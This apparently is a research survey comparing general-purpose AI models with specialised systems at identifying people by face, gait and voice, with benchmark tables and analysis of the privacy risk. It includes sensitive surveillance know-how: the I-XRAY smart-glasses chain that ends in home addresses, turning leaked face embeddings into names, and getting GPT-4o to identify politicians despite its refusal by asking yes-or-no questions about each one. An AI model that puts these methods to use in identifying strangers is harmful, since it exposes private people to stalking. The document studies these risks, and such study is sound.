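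General-purpose models compare pairs one at a time, which makes them far slower than an embedding search. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) report that 10,000 comparisons between people took about 20 days per model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Each comparison took almost three minutes because most people had several photos and the model compared every photo of one person with every photo of the other. At this rate, looking for one person among a million would take more than five years. Using a single photo of each person would be much faster, but still far slower than an embedding search.

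### Comparing two strangers

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of accuracy. It tested 27 open models by showing them pairs of cropped faces and asking whether both were of the same person. Each test had 6,000 pairs, half of them genuine matches, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares the best open model, used zero-shot, with the better of two specialised networks.

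| Test | Photos in each pair | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary web photos | 93.28% | 99.83% |
| CFP-FF | Both from the front | 93.11% | 99.99% |
| CFP-FP | One from the front, one in profile | 86.93% | 98.27% |
| CPLFW | Different angles | 75.28% | 92.08% |
| CALFW | Different ages | 71.95% | 95.45% |
| AgeDB-30 | 30 years apart | 66.03% | 98.28% |
| Average | | 81.10% | 97.31% |

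On average, the open model made seven times as many mistakes as the specialised one. With photos taken 30 years apart, it made twenty times as many. Nine of the 27 models had an average accuracy within a percentage point of random guessing. On another benchmark with four ethnic groups, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly judged 76.7% of pairs labelled Caucasian and 60.4% of those labelled African, while the specialised network scored at least 97.7% in every group.

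More photos of each person seem to help. Öztürk and colleagues averaged a model's scores over all the photos of two people. Qwen2-VL-7B's equal error rate was 8.5% on a collection with about 20 images or video frames per person and 34.4% on one with far fewer. The collections differ in other ways too, but the researchers attribute the gap to the number of images.

Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers pose the question. InternVL3-8B had scored 87.9% on LFW in the yes-or-no test. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt et al., 2026) tested the same model on 200,000 pairs of uncropped LFW photos, asking for a similarity score between 0 and 1. The model's equal error rate was 3.3%, equivalent to about 97% accuracy. The pairs were different, and the researchers could choose the best threshold afterwards, but much of the earlier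 shortfall evidently came from the test rather than the model.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also combined models. Two models scored each pair of photos and gave reasons, and a third used the photos, scores and reasons to produce a final score. The last two columns below show how many genuine matches each system missed when the threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 or per 10,000 pairs of different people.

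| System | Equal error rate | Missed at 1 in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace (specialised) | 5.57% | 6.12% | 6.20% |
| AdaFace (specialised) | 5.62% | 6.05% | 6.13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.30% | 6.88% | 21.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.52% | 15.50% | 42.65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.29% | 34.13% | 63.58% |
| Gemma, with scores and reasons from the other two | 1.06% | 7.20% | 30.52% |

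The general-purpose models appear to have overtaken the specialised ones on equal error rate, but the specialised results are suspicious. Making the threshold ten times stricter barely changed how many matches the specialised models missed, so about 6% of genuine pairs must have scored as low as strangers do. By contrast, a specialised network had an error rate of only 0.17% on LFW in the 2025 test. LFW photos often include bystanders, and software that cropped the wrong face would produce this pattern. The general-purpose models saw the whole photo, so they could also have used clothing or a background that two pictures shared, although they were instructed to ignore both.

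Even with this handicap, the specialised networks missed far fewer matches at the strictest threshold, which is the one that matters for searching a large gallery. Standalone models mostly returned scores in steps of 0.05, too coarse to control false matches precisely. Combining models lowered the equal error rate but raised Gemma's share of missed matches at the strictest threshold from 21% to 31%. Much of the benefit came from simple averaging. When the third model received only the two scores, some different models gave identical results. The researchers attribute this to the models taking the mean of the scores.

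### Faces the model already knows

LFW contains photos of people who appeared in the news, and CFP contains photos of celebrities. A model that recognises the same film star in both photos can answer "yes" without comparing the features of the two faces.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen et al., 2026) tested how much this helps. Models were shown a face and asked which of four others belonged to the same person. Some faces were of celebrities the model could name, and others were AI-generated faces of people who don't exist. All were of East Asian men, so the models could not rely on sex or ethnicity. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 83.9% of the time for celebrities and 65.7% for AI-generated faces, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B scored 77.1% and 41.1%.

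Benchmarks built from famous faces therefore probably overstate how well these models compare private people.

The gap may not last. Shahgir and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the faces directly, instead of asking for an answer in words. This raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on unknown faces from 41.1% to 70.8%, so the model had already extracted information that it didn't use in its answers. Training it to match random scribbles, with no faces in the training data, also raised its accuracy on unknown faces, to 60.4%. A developer who improves a model's ability to compare fine visual detail, perhaps for medical scans or circuit boards, could therefore unintentionally make it better at matching strangers' faces.

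### Infrared and thermal images

Security cameras often record in near infrared at night, while identity documents carry ordinary colour photos. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested whether open models can match faces across such sensors. It used 1,000 genuine and 1,000 false pairs for each comparison but did not test forensic sketches. The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B with xEdgeFace, a specialised network adapted to infrared. "Found" is the share of genuine pairs accepted at the threshold that let through 1% of false pairs.

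| Colour photo compared with | Qwen3-VL-8B: equal error rate | Qwen3-VL-8B: found | xEdgeFace: equal error rate | xEdgeFace: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near infrared (MCXFace collection) | 2.9% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Near infrared (CASIA collection) | 2.9% | 35.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Short-wave infrared | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Thermal (MCXFace collection) | 28.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 82.0% |
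| Thermal (Polarimetric collection) | 12.9% | 25.4% | 1.6% | 97.7% |

The model had the same equal error rate on both near-infrared collections but found 86% of matches in one and 35% in the other. Showing the model one matching and one non-matching pair as examples raised its equal error rate on near-infrared images from 2.9% to 8.8%.

Part of the specialised system's advantage comes from training on images from the relevant sensor. EdgeFace, the same network without infrared training, had an equal error rate of 22.8% on the Polarimetric thermal images, worse than Qwen3-VL-8B's 12.9%, though it still found more matches at the 1% threshold. For now, a general-purpose model poses little risk to someone who appears only in thermal footage.

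### Naming a face with only a list of names

CLIP, a general-purpose model released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from about 400 million images and their captions. It maps images and phrases to embeddings in the same space, where a photo of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". Captions often contain names, so CLIP also learned to place many people's faces close to their names.

Rubab and colleagues used this to name people without a gallery of faces. They put the names of 500 celebrities into phrases such as "a portrait photo of [name]" and averaged the text embeddings for each name. For each photo, they chose the name whose embedding was closest to the photo's. CLIP named the right celebrity 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

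They also asked whether somebody holding only a stored face embedding, without the photo, could do the same. A specialised network's numbers mean nothing to CLIP, so the researchers computed both kinds of embedding for 3,500 photos and looked for a matrix *W* that converts one into the other:

*c* ≈ (*a* − mean of *a*) *W* + mean of *c*

Here *a* is the specialised network's embedding and *c* is CLIP's embedding of the same photo. Finding *W* takes a few seconds and needs no names. In a test on 150 people whose photos were not used to fit *W*, converted embeddings from the best specialised network gave the right name 63.0% of the time. For two networks with an older design, the figure was about 17%.

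A leaked database of face embeddings is therefore less anonymous than it looks. Someone who obtained it could also search it by description, such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair", about as accurately as if they had the photos, and could generate a face from each embedding. The generated faces usually had the right hair, age group and expression, but specialised networks did not recognise them as the original person.

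This works only for people whom CLIP has learned to associate with a name. Rubab and colleagues repeated the naming test on LFW, using the number of photos it contains of each person as a rough measure of how often that person appears online.

| Photos of the person in LFW | Named from the photo | Named from a stored embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% | 22.1% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% | 28.9% |
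| 11–50 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| More than 50 | 87.1% | 95.2% |

Even the people in the first row had appeared in the news, and researchers have copied and shared LFW since 2007. For a dental receptionist who has never been in a newspaper, the true figure is probably close to zero. The list must also contain her name, or the method will pick somebody else's unless a threshold stops it.

Such a threshold also prevents the system from naming some people who are on the list. When only half the people were on the list, and the threshold allowed 1% of the others to receive a name, CLIP correctly named 55.5% of listed people from their photos. At these rates, if only one passer-by in 100 were on the list, the system would name 990 unlisted people for every 555 listed people it named correctly, so at most 36% of the names it gave would be right.

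### When a model fails to name a celebrity

Some open models can name very few people from their faces. Shahgir and colleagues showed InternVL3.5-14B four pictures each of 21 very famous people. It recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once, and nobody else. It twice misidentified Lionel Messi as Ronaldo. An AI image generator had made the pictures from real photos, which might have distorted the faces. But when tested on such pictures of a set of 14 celebrities, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 10 of them at least once, while InternVL3.5-14B recognised none.

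The model seems to have been unable, rather than unwilling, to identify most of the people, because it usually gave a name. Of its 84 answers, 9 were right, 65 gave a wrong name and only 10 said it could not identify the person.

When a commercial model doesn't name someone, it may be refusing rather than unable. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2026) tested whether a May 2024 version of GPT-4o could find leading politicians in Instagram stories and posts from Germany's 2021 election. The model usually replied that it could not identify individuals when asked who was in a picture, but it answered when asked whether the picture showed a particular politician. On a measure that balances precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, it scored 0.89 for stories and 0.91 for posts. FaceNet512, a specialised network given about 15 reference photos per politician, scored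 0.74 and 0.87.

GPT-4o had an advantage over FaceNet512 because it saw the whole picture, including any captions and party logos. But the example shows that a refusal is weak evidence that a model can't recognise a face. A searcher with ten suspects could have asked a yes-or-no question about each one.

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well a newer closed model can recognise famous faces. Bao and colleagues replaced the face of a famous person in well-known photographs with an invented one. They then showed models each face on its own and asked whether it was the named person. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted the real face and rejected the false one for 81 of 119 photographs (68%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The open model Kimi K3 did so for 55 (46%).

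Refusals can make a test understate a model's ability to recognise faces, but tests can also overstate it. When the researchers showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the whole edited photographs and asked only whether they were authentic, it named the missing person in 74.2% of its answers. The face was gone, so the model must have got the name from the rest of the scene. A model can therefore score highly at naming people in famous photographs because it remembers the photographs.

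Researchers can separate these explanations by cropping to the face, including false faces, and counting refusals apart from wrong names. Hardly anyone has done this for the strongest commercial models on faces of private people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left commercial models out because the licences of the face collections did not permit their use. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) reports a small test that used the lines on people's foreheads instead of whole faces. GPT-4o, the best of the three commercial models at matching these lines, had an equal error rate of about 25%. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

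### Face search engines and smart glasses

A general-purpose model with access to a face recognition service doesn't need to recognise faces itself. Face search engines such as PimEyes collect photos from public web pages, compute an embedding for every face and store it with the page's address. When a user uploads a photo of a stranger, the engine returns pages with similar faces.

Those pages seldom identify the person on their own. One might be a company's staff list, another the results of a charity run, and a third a wedding blog showing forty guests. Someone has to open them, work out which name belongs to the face and discard the lookalikes. A language model can do this in seconds. It might find that the staff list and the race results share a name, and that the man on the wedding blog is thirty years too old. It can then use the name to look for an address or assemble a profile, which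 the agent described by Chen and colleagues did for less than $3.

Little-known people are hard for a model to name from memory, but this protects them less when a search engine matches the face and the model only reads the pages it finds. CLIP named only 16% of the LFW people with one photo in the collection, whereas a search engine needs just one indexed photo on a page that also gives the name. A model's refusal to identify faces may not prevent this, because the model can be given only the text of the pages.

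In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system for identifying strangers through smart glasses. One of them wore Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which streamed video to Instagram. A computer monitored the stream, detected faces and sent them to PimEyes. A language model extracted likely names from the results, and the program then looked up details such as home addresses on people-search sites and sent them to a phone. The students filmed themselves greeting strangers by name and did not release the code. I-XRAY was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, so it provides no reliable error rate.

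The glasses supplied only a camera that bystanders were unlikely to notice, and existing services did the rest, including the face recognition. Leaving face recognition out of the glasses therefore doesn't prevent this use as long as they can send pictures to another device. A phone held at chest height would also work, though more people would notice it.

The chain can let someone on a train identify the stranger opposite by looking at them for a few seconds, rather than by following them home. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on which photos the search engine has indexed. A better language model would sort the results more reliably, but it could not find a person who has no named photo online. Many people cannot be sure that they have no such photo, since an employer, a sports club or a cousin may have posted one without asking.

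## Recognising people by gait

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. It can work at a distance, when a person's face is hidden under a hood or only a few pixels wide, and the person does not have to cooperate or know about the camera.

Video of a person walking usually contains clues other than gait, and a system may rely on those instead. Gait in the strict sense means movement, such as the length of a stride or the swing of an arm. Most gait systems also use body shape, because the outline of a walking person shows both. Person re-identification, the task of finding one person in images from different cameras, uses anything visible, including the face, build and clothes. A red coat may be enough to match someone across cameras over a single afternoon.

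### From a video to a match

A typical system first tracks each pedestrian and crops every frame to that person. A second program separates the body from the background and leaves a silhouette, a black-and-white outline often only 64 by 44 pixels. Other systems estimate where the joints are and keep a skeleton instead. A neural network trained on labelled walks then turns the sequence into an embedding, often with separate features for horizontal strips of the body. The system compares this embedding with those in a gallery and ranks the people there. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches that put the right person first.

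From the side, a walker's outline shows the legs opening and closing. From the front, the legs overlap and the outline mostly shows the width of the shoulders. A backpack adds a bulge, and a long coat can hide the thighs. A skeleton of estimated joint positions leaves out the shape of the coat, but the software may misplace the joints if something blocks the legs or the person is far away.

*MMGait* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on 1,015 people. Participants walked a route shaped like a five-pointed star, so the cameras recorded them walking in ten directions. They walked it twice normally, once with their own backpack, and once after changing their upper and lower garments. The researchers trained the systems on 300 people and tested them on the other 715. Each search used a walk with a backpack or changed clothes to look for the same person walking normally, recorded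 from a different angle.

In the easier test, the gallery held two normal walks per person from one angle, up to 1,430 recordings in total. The harder test added all the other people's recordings from every angle and condition, bringing the total to up to about 28,600. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for the best method tested on each kind of input.

| Input | Backpack, small gallery | Changed clothes, small gallery | Backpack, large gallery | Changed clothes, large gallery |
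|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 98.9% | 73.7% | 94.0% | 47.0% |
| Two-dimensional skeleton | 80.9% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| Colour video | 99.6% | 58.3% | 99.2% | 38.5% |
| Infrared video | 99.2% | 76.1% | 97.2% | 54.8% |
| Laser scanner (depth map) | 94.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 55.6% |
| Radar (point cloud) | 26.8% | 23.2% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Colour video gave the best results when people only put on a backpack, but it did worse than plain silhouettes when they changed clothes. The system had evidently learned to recognise outfits as well as people. Even the silhouette scores don't depend entirely on movement. GaitSet, an older method that ignores the order of the frames, ranked the right person first for 92.7% of backpack walks in the small gallery.

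Camera angles, as well as size, make the larger gallery harder to search. It shows the other people from the same angle as the walk being matched, but shows the right person only from a different angle. A system that relies partly on camera angle to match walks will therefore favour the wrong people. A real archive might show the right person from several angles, which would make the search easier.

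*MMGait* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with 725 participants, also tested people who walked normally both times. A silhouette system ranked the right person first in 98.7% of those searches, but in only 58.7% after a change of clothes.

Methods that score well in the laboratory can also do badly outdoors or in crowds. In figures compiled in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a skeleton method called GaitTR scored 94.7% for normal walking on CASIA-B, a laboratory collection of 124 people, but 7.2% on Gait3D, which contains everyday footage of 4,000 people. The best silhouette systems reach about 78% on Gait3D and 83% on GREW, a collection from 882 cameras in public places.

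### Pretrained models inside gait systems

Many recent gait systems contain a large pretrained model. The model supplies features, and a network trained on labelled walks learns to identify people from them, so the pretrained model may not be able to recognise a walker on its own. BigGait, for example, takes features of colour video from a large vision model. GaitLLM passes the output of a gait network through a language model.

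*SilLang* (Zhan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) converts the outline of the body, and its changes from frame to frame, into units resembling the tokens that language models use for text. It passes these through a language model with fixed parameters and combines the output with features from an ordinary gait network. This raised rank-1 accuracy from 74.4% to 76.9% on Gait3D and from 77.7% to 80.6% on GREW. GaitLLM reached 76.5% and 79.8% with the same kind of gait network. In shorter training runs, for which Zhan and colleagues reproduced the baseline, the gain on Gait3D was only one percentage point, or ten of the 1,000 test searches.

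Some of these gains may have little to do with what the language model knows. Huang and colleagues gave a gait network text embeddings for the eight phases of a step, such as "initial contact" and "mid swing". Mean accuracy on CCPG, a dataset focused on clothing changes, rose from 85.5% to 87.3%. It still reached 86.9% when the researchers replaced the text embeddings with numbers that the network learned from scratch. The text made more difference on Gait3D, where accuracy was 73.6% without either, 74.1% with the learned numbers and 76.2% with the text embeddings.

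Pretrained vision models appear to help more. *Language-Guided and Motion-Aware Gait Representation for Generalizable Recognition* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LMGait, which combines one with text about arm and leg movements. LMGait scored 88.5% on CCPG, compared with 87.2% for BigGait and 83.3% for a strong silhouette system. On night-time footage from another collection, the silhouette system scored 28.0%, BigGait 85.3% and LMGait 87.0%. BigGait and LMGait both take colour video as input, so comparing them with the silhouette system does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Much of the night-time gap probably arises because software has difficulty extracting a clean outline from a dark picture. LMGait needs its text encoder only during training, so it identifies people without running a language model.

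The newest work, *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding* (2026), replaces the generic pretrained vision model used in some gait recognition systems with one trained to recognise 15 attributes of people's bodies and movements.

### Zero-shot tests

No published study seems to have tested whether a general-purpose model can identify people zero-shot by gait alone. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on silhouettes of people walking. It could recognise the phase of a step but struggled with details such as locating the right leg. Everyone goes through the same phases, so this ability doesn't help tell walkers apart. The results for SilLang and LMGait don't answer the question either, because they measure complete systems trained to identify walkers.

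Researchers have tested general-purpose models on person re-identification, mostly with still images. *MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could match a picture of a person to the one picture out of four that showed the same person. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 92.3% of ordinary photos and 78.6% of photos in which the person had changed clothes. It scored 63.1% when matching infrared images to colour photos and 59.7% with thermal images. Several other models, including Grok-4, did no better than guessing on the ordinary photos.

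Li and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's mistakes on thermal images and found that the model often focused on small differences between jackets and gave too little weight to posture. In their video test, models matched clips to written descriptions produced by GPT-4.1, so the test did not measure gait recognition. Choosing among four people is also much easier than searching a camera network.

Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, tested a more realistic search. They used CHIRLA, a collection of images of 22 people recorded by seven office cameras over seven months, with changes of clothes between sessions. Two specialised systems, DIFFER and SapiensID, each proposed up to eight matches. When their top matches differed, which happened in 60% of searches, Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model with no extra training for the task, reordered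 the combined list.

| Method | Rank-1, average of four tests | Rank-1, images from different days |
|---|---|---|
| DIFFER | 45.1% | 30.9% |
| SapiensID | 51.4% | 35.5% |
| Best fixed way of combining their scores | 55.0% | 41.0% |
| Both, with Qwen3.6-27B settling disagreements | 64.4% | 46.9% |

The gain of 12.9 percentage points over SapiensID is large (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 16.8). It shows that a general-purpose model can improve on specialised systems at the last step of a search, after those systems have reduced the gallery to a shortlist. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues note that general-purpose models are less accurate than specialised ones when used alone, and that using them to scan a large gallery is impractical.

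The test also suited the general-purpose model in some ways. Neither specialised system had been trained on CHIRLA, and one adapted to its cameras might do better. *DIFFER* (2025) reports rank-1 scores of 68.5% and 58.2% on two other collections with changed clothes, though those collections may be easier. The images were sharp enough to show faces, so Qwen may have relied heavily on faces. Its answers were also somewhat unstable. In a version of the test with shorter lists, reordering the candidates changed its first choice in 18% to 31% of the disputed searches. In one case it treated long hair as a sign that someone was a woman and moved three correct images from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

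Fine-tuning can improve a general-purpose model's ability to re-identify people. *ChatReID* (Niu, 2025) reports the best results to date on ten re-identification benchmarks after three stages of training. However, this training makes the model a specialised tool, so the results give little evidence of what someone could do with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

### Letting a model choose the tools

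A model may not need to recognise people by gait itself if it can call a system that does. *FusionAgent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent around Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model. Given a video, the agent calls a specialised face, gait or body system. Once that system returns an identification, the agent can call another system or give its answer. For instance, it should call the face system when the face is clearly visible, but not when the person is seen from behind.

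The researchers fine-tuned the model, so this is not zero-shot use either. They rewarded it for making valid calls, identifying the right person and choosing combinations of systems that worked well across the training data. Training took about four hours on four data-centre processors.

Someone in the gallery then receives a combined score:

combined score = (*a* + Σ *z*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the person's score from the first system chosen, and *n* is the number of systems used. The sum covers every chosen system, including the first, that ranks the person among its top few candidates. For each of these, *s*ₘ is the person's score and *z*ₘ is how many standard deviations that score lies above the system's average. A system therefore adds most when one candidate stands out clearly.

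FusionAgent could choose a gait system on only one of the three test collections, CCVID. The table compares FusionAgent with each system alone and with QME, a learned method that always uses all three systems. The last column shows how many people in the gallery each method missed when the threshold let 1% of people outside the gallery match someone in it.

| Method on CCVID | Rank-1 | Genuine pairs accepted, at 1% false matches | People in the gallery missed |
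|---|---|---|---|
| Face (AdaFace) | 94.0% | 75.7% | 13.0% |
| Body (CAL) | 81.4% | 66.3% | 52.8% |
| Gait (BigGait) | 76.7% | 49.7% | 71.1% |
| All three (QME) | 94.1% | 76.2% | 12.3% |
| FusionAgent | 93.4% | 85.9% | 10.1% |

FusionAgent improved verification and searches that include outsiders, but its rank-1 accuracy was slightly lower than QME's. The same was true on MEVID, a collection of surveillance video, where FusionAgent scored 54.7% and QME scored 55.7%.

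The last column matters most for identifying passers-by. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 100 of them are in the gallery. At these rates, gait alone would find about 29 of the 100 and wrongly match 99 of the other 9,900. FusionAgent would find about 90, with the same number of false matches. BigGait had not been trained on CCVID, so a gait system adapted to that dataset might do better, but AdaFace had not been trained on it either.

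It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the model's choices. On the third collection, LTCC, which contains still images and was tested without a gait system, QME missed 64.3% of the people in the gallery and FusionAgent missed 51.0% in the most direct comparison. When Zhu and colleagues kept the agent's choices but combined the scores with older formulas, the miss rate was still about 63%. With the new formula and one fixed pair of body systems, it was 53.4%. Most of the gain on LTCC therefore came from the formula. Choosing systems separately for each image lowered the miss rate by only another 2.4 percentage points, much less than the variation between trials.

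FusionAgent also used the gait system less often than the other two systems on CCVID, because faces in those videos were usually clear. This result is good evidence that a general-purpose model can help someone search video without mastering gait recognition, but weak evidence that gait adds much to such a search. A harder test would hide the faces, change the clothes and compare the agent's results with and without the gait system.

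Even a perfect gait recognition system needs earlier footage of the person for comparison. Named photos are common online, but labelled recordings of private individuals walking are probably much rarer, so a stranger with a phone would struggle to name someone this way. The operator of a camera network could do it more easily. If its system links a hooded visitor on Monday to a customer who paid by card on Tuesday, the operator can get the name from the payment record.

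## Recognising voices

Recordings of people talking often come with the speaker's name, which is rare for recordings of people walking. Podcast hosts introduce their guests, and conferences post talks under the speakers' names. Anyone who finds such a recording can compare the voice with one in an anonymous recording.

As with faces, a model can compare two voices (speaker verification), name a speaker from memory or search a gallery of known voices. It can also infer traits such as accent, age or sex. The speaker's words are a separate clue to identity. A model that hears a film star discussing her new film may identify her from her words alone, so a fair test of voice recognition must rule this out.

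### From a recording to a score

A specialised system cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures each slice's energy at different frequencies. A neural network turns these measurements into a list of features for each slice. The system then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the recording, so a three-second recording and a three-minute one produce lists of the same length. A final layer compresses this list into a voice embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used system, also learns to give more weight to the most informative slices.

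Developers train such a network on labelled recordings of thousands of people. VoxCeleb2, a collection taken from YouTube, has 5,994 speakers in its training set. The trained system scores a pair of recordings by the angle between their embeddings, as face recognition systems do.

The standard test is VoxCeleb1-O, a list of pairs of recordings from celebrity interviews. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (Reuter and Jessen, 2025) reports an equal error rate of 0.90% for a publicly available ECAPA-TDNN model.

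### General-purpose models on the same test

Audio language models are general-purpose models that take sound as well as text. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, tested three open ones zero-shot on VoxCeleb1-O. They joined the two recordings, asked whether the speaker was the same, and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

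The best model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, had an equal error rate of 32.03%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On 1,000 same-speaker pairs and 1,000 different-speaker pairs, guessing would make about 1,000 mistakes, Qwen2.5-Omni about 640 and ECAPA-TDNN about 18.

Even Qwen2.5-Omni's modest lead over guessing may have little to do with recognising individuals. A system that can only tell men from women could match its result almost exactly if half the different-speaker pairs consisted of a man and a woman. The system would reject all of those and accept two thirds of all other pairs at random. It would then wrongly reject a third of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accept a third of the different-speaker pairs, for an equal error rate of 33%. On VoxCeleb1-H, a harder list in which both speakers always have the same gender, Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate rose to 44.70%.

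The scores can also contain information that a user never sees. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to every pair, yet the probabilities behind its answers gave an equal error rate of 33.39%. Kimi-Audio's equal error rate was 62.26%, which is worse than guessing, so reversing its scores would have lowered the rate to about 38%.

Closed models seldom provide such probabilities. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore prompted models to describe both speakers and give a confidence score, from 0 to 100, that the two were the same person. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues. Its last three rows show models with extra training.

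| System | Equal error rate, VoxCeleb1-O | Same-gender pairs, VoxCeleb1-H |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (specialised) | 0.89% | 0.96% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 22.62% | 38.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 32.03% | 44.70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13% | 44.26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, baseline training | 7.01% | 19.31% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, full TS-SP training | 4.37% | 9.43% |
| TinyLLaMA, given ECAPA-TDNN embeddings | 1.87% | 2.20% |

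GPT-4o-audio did better than the open models but made about 25 times as many errors as ECAPA-TDNN. Gemini 3 Flash performed close to chance, although it described the speaker's gender correctly 92% of the time. Even allowing for its mistakes about gender, relying on gender alone should have given it an error rate of roughly 37%, so its confidence scores evidently did not reflect everything it had detected. The models' scores were also coarse, with at most 16 different confidence values.

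### How to present two recordings

*Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a pair of recordings. Half the pairs were of the same speaker, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on recordings longer than six seconds.

| Presentation | Kimi-Audio | Step-Audio 2 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate recordings | 54.5% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
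| Joined end to end | 74.3% | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Joined with a second of silence between | 73.6% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| Overlaid, so both play at once | 50.1% | 49.0% | 53.6% |

A researcher who tried only separate recordings would have concluded that these models could hardly compare voices. However, Ren and colleagues changed the question as well as the layout. They asked how many speakers there were when the recordings were joined, and whether the speakers were the same when the recordings were separate.

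The wording of the question may matter as much as the layout. Li and colleagues also put a silence between the recordings, but they asked Kimi-Audio whether the speaker was the same, and it was right 38% of the time on VoxCeleb1-O. When Ren and colleagues used that layout and asked for the number of speakers, Kimi-Audio was right 70% of the time on VoxCeleb1 pairs in which the different speakers shared a gender. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pairs, but it suggests that a poor zero-shot result is closer to a minimum than to a measure of a model's ability. On the recordings in the table, ECAPA-TDNN scored 95.6%, well above the best result for any presentation.

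Newer closed models have narrowed the gap somewhat. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 200 pairs of expressive speech recordings, half of which had the same speaker in both recordings. Three specialised systems scored between 81.5% and 89.5%. The best general-purpose model scored 69.0% when the recordings were separate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.0% when the two were joined by a beep. With 200 pairs, sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so the benefit of joining them may be due to chance.

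*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) used an easier task. Models heard a speaker and chose which of three versions of another line had the same voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 81.5% of the time and GPT-4o-audio 40.7%, where guessing would average 33%. Methods based on ECAPA-TDNN scored 91% to 99%. GPT-4o-audio was the best general-purpose model in the test by Thebaud and colleagues but one of the weaker ones here, so neither test reliably ranks developers.

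Lee and colleagues also found that models relied more on words than on sound. When they added the other participants' side of a conversation as text, models often failed to detect that a speaker's voice had switched from a man's to a woman's. This is a serious weakness for comparing voices, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the speaker's name.

### Extra training and a second language

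Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to compare voices. Their baseline method used 200,000 labelled pairs and adjusted a small set of added parameters in both the audio and language parts of the model. This cut the equal error rate on VoxCeleb1-O from 32.03% to 7.01%.

The full method first trained the audio part to distinguish the 5,994 VoxCeleb2 speakers, much as developers train a specialised system. It then froze that part and trained the language part to compare pairs. The error rate fell to 4.37%, and on same-gender pairs it was less than half the baseline's. The training ran on two processors, so a small company could do it, but it turns the model into a specialised tool for this task.

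Li and colleagues also calculated an error cost for a setting in which one pair in 100 is a match. A system that rejects every pair has a cost of 1. All the zero-shot models scored 1.000, no better than rejecting every pair. The fully trained model scored 0.611, so it would be much less useful for searching a large gallery than its equal error rate suggests.

The benefit of the added training stage disappeared on CN-Celeb, which contains recordings of Chinese celebrities. The equal error rate was 31.93% without training, 16.49% with the baseline method and 16.74% with the full method. All the training speakers came from VoxCeleb, where English is the main language, so the first stage may have taught the model differences that help separate those speakers but not the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They note that specialised systems also have difficulty with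 unfamiliar kinds of recording.

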